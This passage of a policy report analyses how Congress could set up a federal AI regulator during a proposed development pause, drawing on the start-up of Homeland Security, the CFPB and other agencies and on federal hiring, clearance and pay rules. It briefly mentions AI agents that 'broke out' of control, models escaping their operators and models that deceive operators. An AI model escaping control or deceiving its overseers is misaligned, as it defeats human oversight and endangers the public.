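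But a congressional committee can't do a regulator's job, because it can't issue licenses or fine companies. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress also can't give it a veto over an agency's rules. The atomic energy committee had an agency to supervise, the Atomic Energy Commission. Slotkin may want an agency for AI as well. The headline of McNamara (2026), *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*, mentions only the moratorium, but the page's title adds an "oversight agency." Her press release, which Targeted News Service carried, refers more vaguely to a safety "governance and oversight structure."

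The proposed pause would need a statute, which Trump could veto. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek she is not sure that a legal mechanism exists for a federal pause on the whole industry. She expects narrower measures, such as product liability and tighter export controls. She is probably right about existing law, but Congress could create a mechanism, as the Sanders–Casar bill tries to do.

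Two parts of Slotkin's pause would be fairly easy to enforce without a new regulator, because the Commerce Department already controls chip exports and a data center is too big to build in secret. The pause on developing models would be harder to enforce, because from outside a data center, a training run looks like any other heavy computing. The bigger gap is that Newsweek's account of the plan includes no condition for ending the pause, so it is unclear whether it would last until an agency is in place, until the new committee produces a law, or until a set date.

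Slotkin (2026), in *Now is the moment for action*, asks for guardrails "Now. Not in a year or two." Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the secretary of commerce, would take a little more time to choose the right design. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), she proposes a temporary study commission of legislators, former officials, AI developers and independent experts, with six months to make its first report. The commission would assess what capacity the government needs and how fast it can build it. Baird would immediately require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside companies.

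Baird cites as a precedent a private task force that began work in April 2002, after the September 11 attacks, and within six months produced a plan for sharing intelligence. Agencies began to adopt its ideas before Congress made them law. Six months is a long time in AI, but Congress is unlikely to create a department any faster. If the commission worked while Congress was still debating, it would add little delay.

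| Proposal | Body and leadership | Powers over companies | Deadlines | Link to a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | Commerce office under a Senate-confirmed under secretary | Review models and forbid their release | Office in 180 days, rules in one year, reviews in 90 days | None |
| Rivas, H.R. 9323 | Department under a secretary | No licenses or fines in PRIA's summary | Auditors' report in 180 days | None |
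| Sunstein | Commission with five members | Rules, investigations, fines and emergency orders, perhaps licenses | Report on dangers in 90 days | None, but emergency orders could stop particular projects |
| Khanna's model, the nuclear commission | Commission with five members | Licenses, inspections and fines | 18 months for a new reactor, under a 2025 order | None, but companies must wait for a license |
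| Slotkin | Joint committee of Congress, possibly with an agency | Committee: hearings and bills | Wants action "now" | Immediate pause, with no exit condition in Newsweek's account |

### One regulator or many

The best argument for a single regulator is the shortage of experts. If the FDA, the FTC and the highway safety agency each tried to hire people who understand frontier models, they would bid against one another, and each might end up with three. In a single office, those nine people could check each other's work and use what they learn from one company's model when they test the next.

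A single body could also concentrate on the problem. The secretary of commerce, who oversees CAISI, is also responsible for the census, the weather service and promoting American exports. Promoting exports can conflict with telling an American company to stop. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Rivas's department might have a milder version of this conflict, since it would fund AI projects as well as set safety standards.

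A dedicated regulator would also make it clear who is responsible for a failure. When OpenAI's agents broke out in July, no federal agency had the job of preventing it, so no official had to explain what went wrong to Congress.

The case against centralizing is strongest where AI is part of another product. The FDA already reviews software that helps doctors read scans. If a new department reviewed it too, the maker would need two approvals, and the agencies might make conflicting demands. An AI specialist may know how a model tends to fail without knowing which failures would hurt a patient. Moving the FDA's software experts to the new department would make this problem worse by separating them from colleagues who understand the medicine.

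A sensible division would give one regulator the development of frontier models and leave most uses of AI to the agencies that already oversee each industry. A model's ability to design a pathogen or escape its operators' control depends little on whether a hospital or a bank buys it. S. 5616 and the Sanders–Casar pause both use a computing threshold that roughly follows this division. H.R. 9323 defines AI much more broadly, so the regulator under that bill would need to coordinate constantly with other agencies.

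Capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, is a more serious worry for a frontier regulator. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, they know far more about them than the government does, and an official who is tough on them may lose the chance of a well-paid job later. Representative Thomas Massie thinks the problem begins in Congress, because the industry funds politicians. According to Newsweek, he told his followers that the country needs "a president and cabinet secretaries" who will break the pattern. That would favor a department, which a cabinet secretary would run, but presidents raise money from the same companies.

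Keeping the work inside an existing department does not protect a regulator from industry influence. The Minerals Management Service, in the Interior Department, collected oil revenue and also regulated drilling safety, and investigators found that some of its employees had accepted gifts from oil companies. The government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010. Restricting gifts and later employment in the industry, and rotating inspectors between companies, would probably do more to limit that influence than the choice of where to put the regulator.

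Sunstein raises the possibility of requiring AI companies to fund the commission. A fixed annual charge would make the regulator less dependent on Congress without letting companies withhold payment when they disliked a decision. A fee for each license application would be a mistake under a pause, because the regulator would have no applicants to charge until it had hired its staff and written its rules.

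A single regulator would also make a pause simpler to end. If companies had to wait for rules from the FDA, the FTC and Commerce, the pause would last until the slowest of the three finished. With a single regulator, companies would wait for only one agency, but if it stalled, no other agency could end the pause.

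## From signed law to open office: legal set-up, leaders and money

A new regulator can stall long before it starts writing rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed how earlier agencies had started up and repeatedly found the same problems. Key officials arrived late, which delayed decisions. Agencies had too few employees in the first year and too small a budget, and cramped offices slowed the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* cites these findings in its history of how the Department of Homeland Security began. An AI department could face all of these problems.

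### The opening date and the staff who move

A new agency begins to exist on its effective date, which is the day the president signs the law unless Congress names a later one. For new departments, Congress has usually allowed two to seven months. Little can delay a date written into a statute, but Congress sometimes lets an official choose it. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 banking law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), told the Treasury secretary to choose a date six to twelve months away for the bureau to receive its powers, and he took the full twelve months.

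Under the Sanders–Casar bill, companies would have to stop work during any such gap. Nobody would be writing the rules in that time unless a planning team in another department had already started on them.

Congress can also order existing offices to move into the new agency. Their employees keep their salaries and can stay at their old desks, and the offices' budgets usually move with them. The move begins on a date set in the statute or in a plan from the president, and it usually takes a few months. It takes longer when employees can refuse to go, or when each office has its own payroll and computer systems.

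### An acting head, then a secretary

A president can put someone in charge temporarily within a day. The main routes are the Vacancies Act of 1998, an appointment during a Senate recess, or a clause in the agency's own statute (Hogue, 2008, *Temporarily Filling Presidentially Appointed, Senate-Confirmed Positions*). But Congress wrote the Vacancies Act for posts whose holder has died, resigned or become unable to serve, and it is doubtful that the Act covers a post nobody has ever held. The founding law should therefore specify who runs the department at first. The Homeland Security Act did this by letting the president fill an empty post during the transition with any official the Senate had already confirmed for another job.

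Mistakes in appointing acting leaders can surface years later. In 2020 GAO concluded that Chad Wolf was not validly serving as acting secretary of homeland security, because the department had made mistakes in its order of succession. Federal judges then blocked several of his policies for that reason. An AI company that was refused a charter would certainly check whether the person who signed the refusal had the authority to do so.

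Appointing a permanent secretary starts with a nomination. Since 1981, the Senate has taken an average of 25 days to confirm cabinet secretaries and 112 days to confirm other nominees, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Senate confirmations slow to a crawl*. A department also needs a deputy secretary, under secretaries and a general counsel, and the Senate has become much slower to confirm officials like these. The Partnership's *Time in Committee* (2024) puts the average for all nominees at 69 days under Ronald Reagan and nearly 190 under Joe Biden.

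The Partnership for Public Service's *Fewer nominees, easier confirmations* has the most recent figures, covering the first 400 days of President Trump's second term, up to February 2026. His nominees waited 157 days on average, twice as long as in his first term. The Partnership calls that a record, although Biden's figure is higher, presumably because it covers nearly his whole term.

The delay persisted even though the Senate changed its rules in September 2025 so that it could confirm nominees in batches. By May 2026 it was about to bring the number of civilian nominees confirmed this way to 301, according to the Senate Republican Leader's *Republicans Will Once Again Overcome Democrats’ Nominations Blockade* (2026). Batches save time on the Senate floor, but committees still vet nominees one by one, and many nominations stall at that stage. The Senate can't confirm cabinet secretaries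 in batches.

If the president and the Senate both wanted a secretary of AI, they could probably have one within a month or two of the signing, and most of the other leaders after about five months. The bigger risk is that the president nominates no one. In the 100 days before the Partnership's count, Trump sent the Senate only 25 nominations, less than a third of the historical average. He relied on acting officials instead, one of whom ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention while directing the National Institutes of Health.

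The incoming Democratic Senate could give a nominee a quick hearing, but only Trump can nominate one. If Congress had created the department over his veto, he could leave the top post empty or fill it temporarily with someone who thought the department shouldn't exist.

### Why a stopgap budget can block a new department

A law that creates an agency often doesn't fund it. Congress is supposed to provide the money in twelve appropriations bills before the fiscal year begins on October 1, but it almost never passes them all in time. Instead it passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily keeps the previous year's funding going. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025) found that Congress had needed at least one in all but three of the previous 49 fiscal years, and that agencies spent an average of 118 days on this temporary funding, which takes them to late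 January.

A stopgap is a nuisance for an existing agency, but it can leave a new one with no money at all, because it normally pays only for things the government was already doing. Section 104 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) bars agencies from using the funds to "initiate or resume any project or activity" that had no funding in fiscal 2026, which would include the work of a department that did not exist then.

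Trump signed this stopgap in early September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*), and it expires on December 11. Another stopgap is likely. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, told reporters he hears nobody talking about finishing the regular bills, only about a stopgap until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

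Suppose the president signs an AI department into law on July 1, 2027, and the law provides no money. If Congress works at its average pace, the department gets its first appropriation in late January 2028, about seven months after the signing. The wait could be longer: for fiscal 2007, 2011, 2013 and 2025, Congress never finished most of the regular appropriations bills and ran much of the government on stopgap funding for the whole year.

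Congress can avoid this by attaching exceptions, which budget staff call anomalies, to a stopgap, as it routinely does. The current stopgap lets the FBI spend faster to prepare for the 2028 Olympics and exempts certain nuclear weapons projects from section 104. A single sentence could make an exception for an AI department. Better still, the founding law could include its own appropriation, so that the department wouldn't depend on being remembered in a budget fight months later. The White House's list of requested exceptions for the next stopgap includes missile defense and wildfires, but an administration that disliked the new department would be unlikely to add it.

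If Congress passes neither regular spending bills nor a stopgap, agencies without money shut down. The most recent long shutdown lasted 42 days, from October 1 to November 11, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2025), and Trapnell writes that a lapse after December 11 would be the third of 2026. A shutdown would send home many of the people writing AI rules, but a criminal ban on training large models would stay in force, so companies would have to wait while the rule writers were off work.

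### Offices, secure computers and the right to sign

Once a new agency has money, it can borrow most of its administrative systems and services from an existing department. The CFPB used the Treasury's email system in its first year and had a Treasury service center keep its accounts. Such arrangements take weeks to set up and let an agency hire people before it has permanent offices.

An AI regulator would need secure rooms and computers, which are harder to borrow. Testing whether a model can help build a bioweapon may involve classified information, so security officials would have to accredit the rooms, and the computers would have to pass a security review. Building such rooms can take a year or more, so the department would probably begin in space belonging to an intelligence agency or a national laboratory.

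The department would also have to decide where to test models. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run the model, so it would be a bad idea to bring the weights of several companies' best models into a department that is still setting up its network. Inspectors could instead work on the companies' own machines, which is faster to arrange but means relying on the companies for honest access.

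The department should avoid custom computer systems in its early years. Homeland Security began consolidating its personnel systems in 2003 and has spent at least $262 million without finishing, according to MeriTalk's account of a GAO review.

The last step is delegation. A statute usually gives a department's powers to the secretary, who then has to authorize other people to hire staff, demand documents or approve charters. Lawyers can draft these orders in days once there is a secretary, but until then it may be unclear who can delegate.

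At the CFPB, Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner held the interim powers and delegated them to Elizabeth Warren, then a special adviser, and to other officials. Thorson and Coleman (2011), the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, found that nobody had documented this delegation, except in an agreement about funding. The Treasury's general counsel said the law did not require documentation. That may be right, but an AI department should put every delegation in writing, because the companies it regulates could challenge its authority in court.

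### Homeland Security opened in 60 days

President George W. Bush proposed a Department of Homeland Security on June 6, 2002. Two weeks later he set up a planning office for it within the White House budget office. Planners had therefore been at work for five months when he signed the law on November 25. That day he also sent Congress a reorganization plan, which needed no vote, and said he intended to appoint Tom Ridge as secretary.

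Ridge had run a White House office for homeland security since October 2001, and he knew why a department might be necessary because other parts of the executive branch had resisted his attempts to consolidate the agencies that guarded the border. The Senate received his nomination on January 7, 2003, and confirmed him 94 to 0 on January 22. The department opened two days later.

At that point the department had few people. Many of its agencies, including the Coast Guard, joined on March 1 under the plan that the White House (2002) had prepared. GAO's *Major Management Challenges and Program Risks* (2003) counted 22 agencies to combine, with an estimated 170,000 employees. A department of that size could open so fast because it took over agencies that were already operating. Coast Guard crews, for example, did the same work on March 1 as on February 28, but under a different secretary.

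The new department also avoided the stopgap problem because its agencies already had budgets. The stopgap then in force let the secretary reallocate up to $500 million of their money. The department's first appropriation of its own became law on October 1, 2003, ten months after Bush signed the founding act.

The top jobs took longer to fill. By mid-January 2004, almost a year after the Department of Homeland Security opened, the Senate had confirmed 13 people for about 26 posts that required its approval, though Bush had used other powers to fill some of the rest.

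Combining the agencies took even longer. In 2003 GAO put the effort on its list of high-risk government programs. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2007) noted that mergers of large organizations can take at least five to seven years, even when they are easier than this one. By then the department had met only 78 of 171 expectations set by Bush, Congress and its own plans, according to FMLink's *Six years after 9/11, GAO report finds flaws* (2007).

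By 2013 GAO was satisfied that the 22 agencies had become one department, and it narrowed its concern to management. Currie (2021), in *Department of Homeland Security*, told Congress that the department had fully achieved 18 of the 30 management improvements GAO wanted. In 2025 GAO still listed the department's computer systems and financial management as high-risk.

An AI department would have far less to merge than Homeland Security did, so there is little reason to expect 22 years of trouble. But Homeland Security also had advantages an AI department would lack. It was created after a terrorist attack killed nearly 3,000 people, the president wanted it, no senator voted against confirming its leader, and its employees already knew their jobs. It opened in 60 days under these nearly ideal conditions.

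### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau waited three years for a director

President Barack Obama signed the law creating the CFPB on July 21, 2010. The Treasury had also been planning ahead, and two months earlier it had commissioned a study of how to start an agency.

The Treasury asked the Federal Reserve for the CFPB's first $18.4 million only three weeks after the signing. If the bureau had depended on Congress for money, it would have started in fiscal 2011, one of the years when the government ran on stopgap funding all year.

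The bureau had a year to prepare before receiving its main powers, and it used that year fairly well. The Federal Reserve and Treasury Offices of Inspector General's *Review of CFPB Implementation Planning Activities* (2011) found the bureau's plans sound. By June 30, 2011, the bureau had offered jobs to 349 employees at the agencies whose work it was taking over, and 172 had accepted, with other replies pending. It aimed to have more than 1,200 employees by the end of 2012.

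In mid-June the bureau had filled 19 of 35 jobs at the level below its division heads, and it still lacked a chief financial officer and a chief information officer. It opened in stages, with a complaint center that would handle only credit cards at first and add other products over the following year.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over powers from seven agencies on July 21, 2011, but it had no director. Until it had one, Dodd-Frank let the Treasury secretary use these inherited powers, such as writing rules under older consumer laws and examining banks with more than $10 billion in assets. He generally could not use the new powers that Congress had created for the bureau, so nobody could yet supervise payday lenders and other firms that were not banks, or write rules against abusive practices.

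House Republicans had asked whether the bureau could function at all after that date without a confirmed director. Thorson and Coleman answered that it could, within those limits.

Senate Republicans deliberately kept the director's post vacant. In May 2011, 44 of them said they would block any nominee until Congress changed the bureau's structure, for instance by replacing the director with a commission. Obama nominated Richard Cordray in July, and a filibuster blocked the nomination in December. On January 4, 2012, Obama appointed Cordray anyway, on the theory that the Senate was in recess, and the bureau began supervising nonbank lenders the next day. The Senate confirmed Cordray on July 16, 2013, almost three years after Obama signed the law.

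The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that Obama's appointments to the labor board, made on the same day as Cordray's, were invalid because the Senate's break had been too short. By then Cordray had formally reapproved his earlier decisions, which spared the bureau a lot of trouble.

Despite all this, the bureau met its first big deadlines. It issued a rule on money transfers abroad on January 20, 2012, one day early. On January 10, 2013, 11 days early, it issued a rule requiring mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay. That was about two and a half years after the law was signed, and lenders had another year to comply.

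The Federal Reserve had proposed versions of both rules in the spring of 2011, which gave the bureau a head start. The bureau was much slower with a rule that had neither a draft nor a deadline. Dodd-Frank required it to collect data on loans to small businesses, and it issued that rule in March 2023, after advocacy groups had sued over the delay.

An agency can also be kept from doing its work after it opens. The CFPB has had no Senate-confirmed director since January 31, 2025, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2026). The inspector general also found that stop-work orders from the Trump administration had temporarily kept the bureau from performing some of its statutory duties, the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports. Attempts to cut its staff had a limited effect because courts paused them.

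### Assembled from existing staff, or built new

Most of the other agencies in the table below opened faster than the CFPB, and most started with people who were already doing the work. The exceptions are the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which had to recruit a workforce of airport screeners, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which checks that counterterrorism programs respect people's rights.

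| Agency | Law signed | Opened | Time | Where the staff came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | July 9, 1970 (Nixon sends plan to Congress) | December 2, 1970 | 146 days | Assembled from several departments |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | October 11, 1974 | January 19, 1975 | 100 days | Assembled from the Atomic Energy Commission's regulators |
| Department of Energy | August 4, 1977 | October 1, 1977 | 58 days | Assembled from existing energy agencies |
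| Department of Education | October 17, 1979 | May 4, 1980 | 200 days | Assembled, mostly from one department |
| Department of Homeland Security | November 25, 2002 | January 24, 2003 | 60 days | Assembled from 22 agencies |
| CFPB | July 21, 2010 | July 21, 2011 (powers transferred) | 1 year | Mixed: transfers and new hires |
| TSA | November 19, 2001 | February 17, 2002 (took over screening) | 90 days | Mostly new |
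| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | August 3, 2007 (made independent) | August 2012 (first members confirmed) | 5 years | New |

These are legal opening dates, and Congress chose many of them in advance. They show how quickly an agency could take responsibility for a job, but not how soon it could do the job well. The TSA, for example, could take over screening within 90 days because it kept the airlines' contractors at the checkpoints while it hired their replacements.

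The privacy board is the most worrying case for a new regulator. Congress made it independent of the White House in 2007, and it then had no members for more than four years, mainly because two presidents were slow to nominate them. The statute was in force throughout, but the board could not do its job.

An AI department would be more like the agencies built from scratch. The federal government has few people who test advanced AI models, and CAISI, where some of them work, is small. Congress could transfer CAISI to the new department and borrow specialists from the national laboratories and the National Security Agency. They would give the department a useful core of experts, but would be only a small part of the staff needed to review training plans and monitor every frontier developer.

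The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a much easier start than the department would. It inherited staff who had been licensing reactors for years, and its predecessor's regulations stayed in force, so it could judge an application on its first day. CAISI's staff have never licensed anything and would bring no binding rules to the department.

The CFPB's supervision of payday lenders is a closer match, since the bureau had to start examining firms that no federal agency had examined before. But it could train its people in methods that bank examiners already used. It planned to give new examiners two weeks of orientation and two weeks of practice cases. Nobody has a comparable course for judging whether a training run will produce a model that deceives its operators.

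The CFPB's experience also suggests a risk in drafting the AI law. If Congress copied Dodd-Frank and let an interim official use only the powers inherited from other agencies, that official could do almost nothing, because nearly all of the AI department's powers would be new. The department could be open, with money and some staff, and still be legally unable to issue the rules that would end the pause. Congress can avoid this by giving the acting head all of the secretary's powers.

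With that clause, an appropriation in the founding law, and a president who wants the department to work, it could plausibly open within three to six months, with an acting head and perhaps a few dozen people on loan. If the president opposed the department, appointing even an acting head might take a long time.

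## Finding and hiring the staff

The few dozen people on loan would eventually go back to their home agencies. The department would need its own staff, probably several hundred people, and many of them would need skills that AI companies pay very well for.

### One job, from approval to first day

The federal government took an average of 101 days to hire an employee in fiscal 2024, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), its human resources agency, has set a target of 80 (*FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*, 2026). OPM counts from the day a manager confirms the need for an employee to the employee's first day (*Time-to-Hire data*). The average was 101.2 days in fiscal 2023, four days longer than in 2021 (FEDmanager, *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*).

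These figures are a bit rough, so a difference of a few days between agencies means little. Newhouse (2026) reports in *The watchdog gets watched* that the GAO Office of Inspector General found GAO took about 103 days to fill important jobs such as information technology posts, but that GAO had left some data out of its calculations and was inconsistent about when hiring began.

To hire an engineer who can read a company's training plan and judge which dangerous abilities the model might gain, the department would first have to do a job analysis, which lists the job's tasks and the skills they require. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025), agencies can often reuse an old analysis, but they should write a new one for a job unlike any other they have. A new department would therefore have to write one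 for nearly every job. The tenth engineer would be quicker to hire than the first because the analysis would already exist.

The department then advertises the job on USAJOBS, the government's hiring website. A 2025 hiring plan added four essay questions to the announcements for most jobs, including one about how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. An engineer who wants to regulate AI might struggle to answer that question under a president who has dismissed the idea. Most federal jobs are also open only to US citizens, which rules out many researchers at American AI companies.

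The next step is to assess the applicants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) shows that in 90% of open competitions, agencies relied entirely on a questionnaire in which applicants rated themselves and a résumé check by human resources staff. Since May 2025, agencies have had to include at least one proper assessment, such as a work sample or a structured interview. This is an improvement for a job where the best candidate may have an unusual résumé. But experts have to write the test and grade the answers, and at first the department would have none of its own. It could ask CAISI's staff to help.

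The hiring manager interviews the best applicants and makes an offer. On average, the candidate accepts 55 days after the request to hire and starts work 46 days after that. During those 46 days, ethics officials look for conflicts of interest and security officials begin vetting. Meanwhile, an AI company might offer the candidate a job that starts the following week.

### The security clearance

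Vetting is the step that varies most. In early 2026, it took an average of 148 days from start to finish for high-risk positions, which include those with Top Secret clearances, and 85 days for moderate-risk ones. These averages come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* by the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency group that oversees vetting, and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The high-risk average was 220 days half a year earlier.

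Most new employees don't have to wait that long, because officials can make a preliminary determination that lets them start work while the investigation continues. In the spring of 2026, this determination took an average of 24 days for high-risk jobs. About 80% of workers who go through vetting can start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, although only about half of agencies supplied data.

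If the engineer can start on a preliminary determination, the check fits into the 46 days after she accepts, and hiring her takes about 101 days. If she needs the full clearance first, hiring her takes 55 days plus 148, or nearly seven months. A training plan contains commercial secrets but usually nothing classified, so she could probably start reading plans before her full clearance is done. A colleague who tests whether models can help build nuclear weapons would have to wait for the full clearance. The department could save months by keeping classified work out of as many of its first jobs as possible.

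Using contractors would not avoid the wait for security clearances. ClearanceJobs reports that a defense contractor's employee waits 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, and more than half of that time passes after the investigation has ended, while officials decide the case.

Clearances could also slow down again. Pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the spring, partly because of requests from the military. And the official figures may be unreliable. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a post on a job board for people with clearances, GAO found in December 2025 that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, and that a third of it was off by more than 20%.

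### Hiring after the cuts of 2025

The department would be recruiting for a government that has been shrinking for two years. Trump froze civilian hiring on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, with exceptions for national security, immigration enforcement and public safety. The next month he ordered a plan under which agencies would hire at most one person for every four who left. A new department would have no departing staff to replace, so that ratio, applied literally, would allow it no hires.

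An order of October 15, 2025 requires a committee in each agency to approve every vacancy the agency fills. It also bars new civilian positions unless the order allows them or the law requires them, according to the summary site PolicyRisk. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) notes that the freeze had no end date as of June 2026. The exception for positions that the law requires could cover an AI department's jobs, but only if Congress makes the hiring mandatory, for example by writing in the founding act that the secretary "shall" fill a stated number of jobs rather than "may" hire staff.

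GAO counted about 378,000 departures and 127,000 hires in 2025 at 22 large agencies, whose combined workforce shrank by more than 11%. OPM's figures are 317,000 departures and 68,000 hires, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals; Agencies to Review Senior Executive Staffing*. GAO's totals are higher presumably because they include temporary employees and people who moved between agencies.

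Some of the worst staff losses were at agencies that a new AI department would want to borrow staff from. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, lost 29% of its own employees, and the National Science Foundation lost a third. OPM also lost a third, so it has fewer people to help a new department set up its hiring. Nearly half of the agencies' personnel chiefs had been in their jobs for less than a year in January 2026, according to the CHCO Council's *2025 Report to Congress* (2026).

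The cuts also left many experienced civil servants looking for work. Former career employees can generally return without competing against the public, so the department could quickly rehire lawyers, budget officers and people who know how to write a regulation, though they may not want to come back. Younger people also seem wary of federal work. Newhouse (2026), in *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest*, describes OPM's director, Scott Kupor, and the transportation secretary pitching federal careers to students in Texas in November, after the administration had ended many such careers.

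### What the government can pay

In 2026 the ordinary federal pay scale is capped at $197,200 a year, even in the most expensive cities. OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, more than seven times that cap, and the best-known researchers can get far more.

Congress or OPM can raise the pay limit for some jobs. With approval from OPM and the White House budget office, an agency can pay people in critical positions up to $253,100, but the whole government is limited to 800 such positions. Congress can also give an agency its own pay scale, as it did for the CFPB and other financial regulators.

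Designing a new pay scale can be slow. Congress let the Department of Homeland Security create a special personnel system for cybersecurity experts in 2014, and the department didn't open it until 2021. Adopting a financial regulator's pay scale in the AI department's founding law would be much faster.

None of these pay scales comes close to what AI companies offer, but the department doesn't need to hire everyone the companies want. Some people will take a large pay cut to work on a problem they think could kill everyone, and the UK has recruited several well-known researchers at salaries close to the American pay ceiling.

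Companies that could not train large models during a pause would need fewer people to train them, and some of those people would be looking for work just as the department was hiring. But a company that expected the pause to end within a year or two would try to keep its best researchers.

### Faster hiring and borrowed experts

Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip rating and ranking applicants, along with veterans' preference, the legal advantage for former members of the military. OPM can grant it for a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need, and did so for several kinds of AI jobs in December 2023. The authority mostly shortens the first 55 days of hiring. It doesn't shorten the 46 days that follow or raise pay.

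Managers also have to know about the hiring flexibilities available to them. The Federation of American Scientists reports that 26% of hiring managers did not in fiscal 2024.

A similar power, called Schedule A, covers jobs outside the ordinary competitive process. The Trump administration used it for the Tech Force, a program announced in December 2025 to bring technologists into government for about two years. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* argued that Schedule A could in theory work very quickly, with a technical assessment and interviews adding only a few weeks. The administration hoped the first recruits might start in March, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025).

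In May 2026, five months after the announcement, ten people had started. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by November, half the goal of 1,000, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that hiring took too long even after the program had found recruits. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security reviews of cloud services, wrote in a post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult, and his agency temporarily placed him on leave for it.

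This program is probably the best recent guide to how fast an AI department could hire under current conditions. It had White House backing and the authority to hire quickly, but it still took half a year to hire its first 60 people. The pace then rose to nearly 90 a month, though dozens of agencies could share the work. An AI department would have to find people with rarer skills and do all of its hiring itself.

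A second drawback of fellowships is that the fellows leave. A department that took in 25 two-year fellows a month could never have more than 600 at once, and it would lose each one soon after she became really useful. The Institute for Law & AI suggests letting fellows who finish the program move into permanent federal jobs without competing again. That would help the AI department too, since hiring a proven employee is less risky than hiring a stranger.

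Borrowing staff from other agencies is the fastest remedy, because they already work for the government and often have clearances. But the lending agency has to agree, and many agencies have few experts to spare. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, also lets the government borrow people from universities, some nonprofits and the national laboratories for two years, extendable to four. A university can keep paying its professor's salary, which partly solves the pay problem. The law does not cover people on loan from for-profit companies, which have most of the experience with frontier models.

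### Recruiting from the companies the department would regulate

More than two dozen technology companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, are partners in the Tech Force, according to Fortune (2025). Some of them nominate experienced managers, who take a leave of absence to work for the government and don't have to sell their stock. After their two years, members can apply for full-time jobs at the partner companies, which include OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

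The main legal difficulty was that technology companies pay much of their employees' income in stock that arrives years later, and federal law forbids outside pay for government work. OPM called this an "existential challenge" for the program, since nearly everyone it wanted from the private sector would have such stock. In March 2026 the Department of Justice's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded that recruits can generally keep receiving stock they earned before joining the government.

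Ethics experts were skeptical. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington objected that such recruits "may still be beholden to an outside employer," according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026).

The problem is much worse for an AI regulator than for the Tech Force, because another statute bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. An engineer who owns OpenAI stock could modernize the Agriculture Department's computers without much trouble, but at the AI department she could not decide whether OpenAI gets a charter. She probably couldn't work on the general rules for frontier developers either, because so few companies would be subject to them. During a pause, nearly every important decision would affect the value of her stock.

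A recruit from an AI company could sell the stock she already owns, but not the stock she has yet to receive, and giving that up might cost her more than she would earn in several years at the department. The department could let her build testing tools and train colleagues while others make the decisions. It could also look for people who left the AI companies some time ago or never worked at one.

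Selling stock would not stop employees from hoping for a job at one of the companies later. Congress could forbid employees to work for a regulated company for two years after they leave, but some of the best candidates would then refuse to join. It seems sensible to apply this ban to the people who grant charters and a weaker restriction to those who write software.

### Four hiring drives

The government can hire fast when it wants to. In 2002 the TSA had until November 19, a year after its founding law, to put federal screeners in more than 400 airports. It sorted through about 1.7 million applications and had more than 40,000 passenger screeners in place by the deadline.

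Congress had exempted the TSA's screeners from most civil-service rules, and a contractor did much of the recruiting. The contract's price rose from $104 million to about $742 million. The agency also put many screeners to work before it had finished checking their backgrounds, and by mid-2003 it had dismissed more than 1,200 of them because of what the checks found.

An AI department could copy the exemption and the firm deadline, but training a capable model evaluator would take longer than the roughly 100 hours a new TSA screener needed, and fewer than 1.7 million people would want the job. Mistakes with background checks like the TSA's would also matter more at the AI department, where a single bad hire could steal a company's model.

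In the federal AI hiring drive of 2023–24, agencies sought people more like those the department would need. President Biden ordered the drive in October 2023, and agencies hired about 250 people in the following year, according to the Institute for Law & AI. That is about 21 a month across the entire government, even with direct-hire authority. Many of the recruits helped agencies use AI rather than testing frontier models.

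Many of them were also gone by the spring of 2025. New federal employees usually serve a probationary period of one or two years, during which an agency can fire them easily. The incoming Trump administration told agencies to decide which probationary employees to keep, and it closed or gutted several of the technology teams that had taken recruits. A president who opposed the department could dismiss its newest employees the same way, and at first all of its employees would be new. Congress could exempt them from probation or require a good reason for any dismissal, though *Trump v. Slaughter* may have left such protections for senior officials open to challenge.

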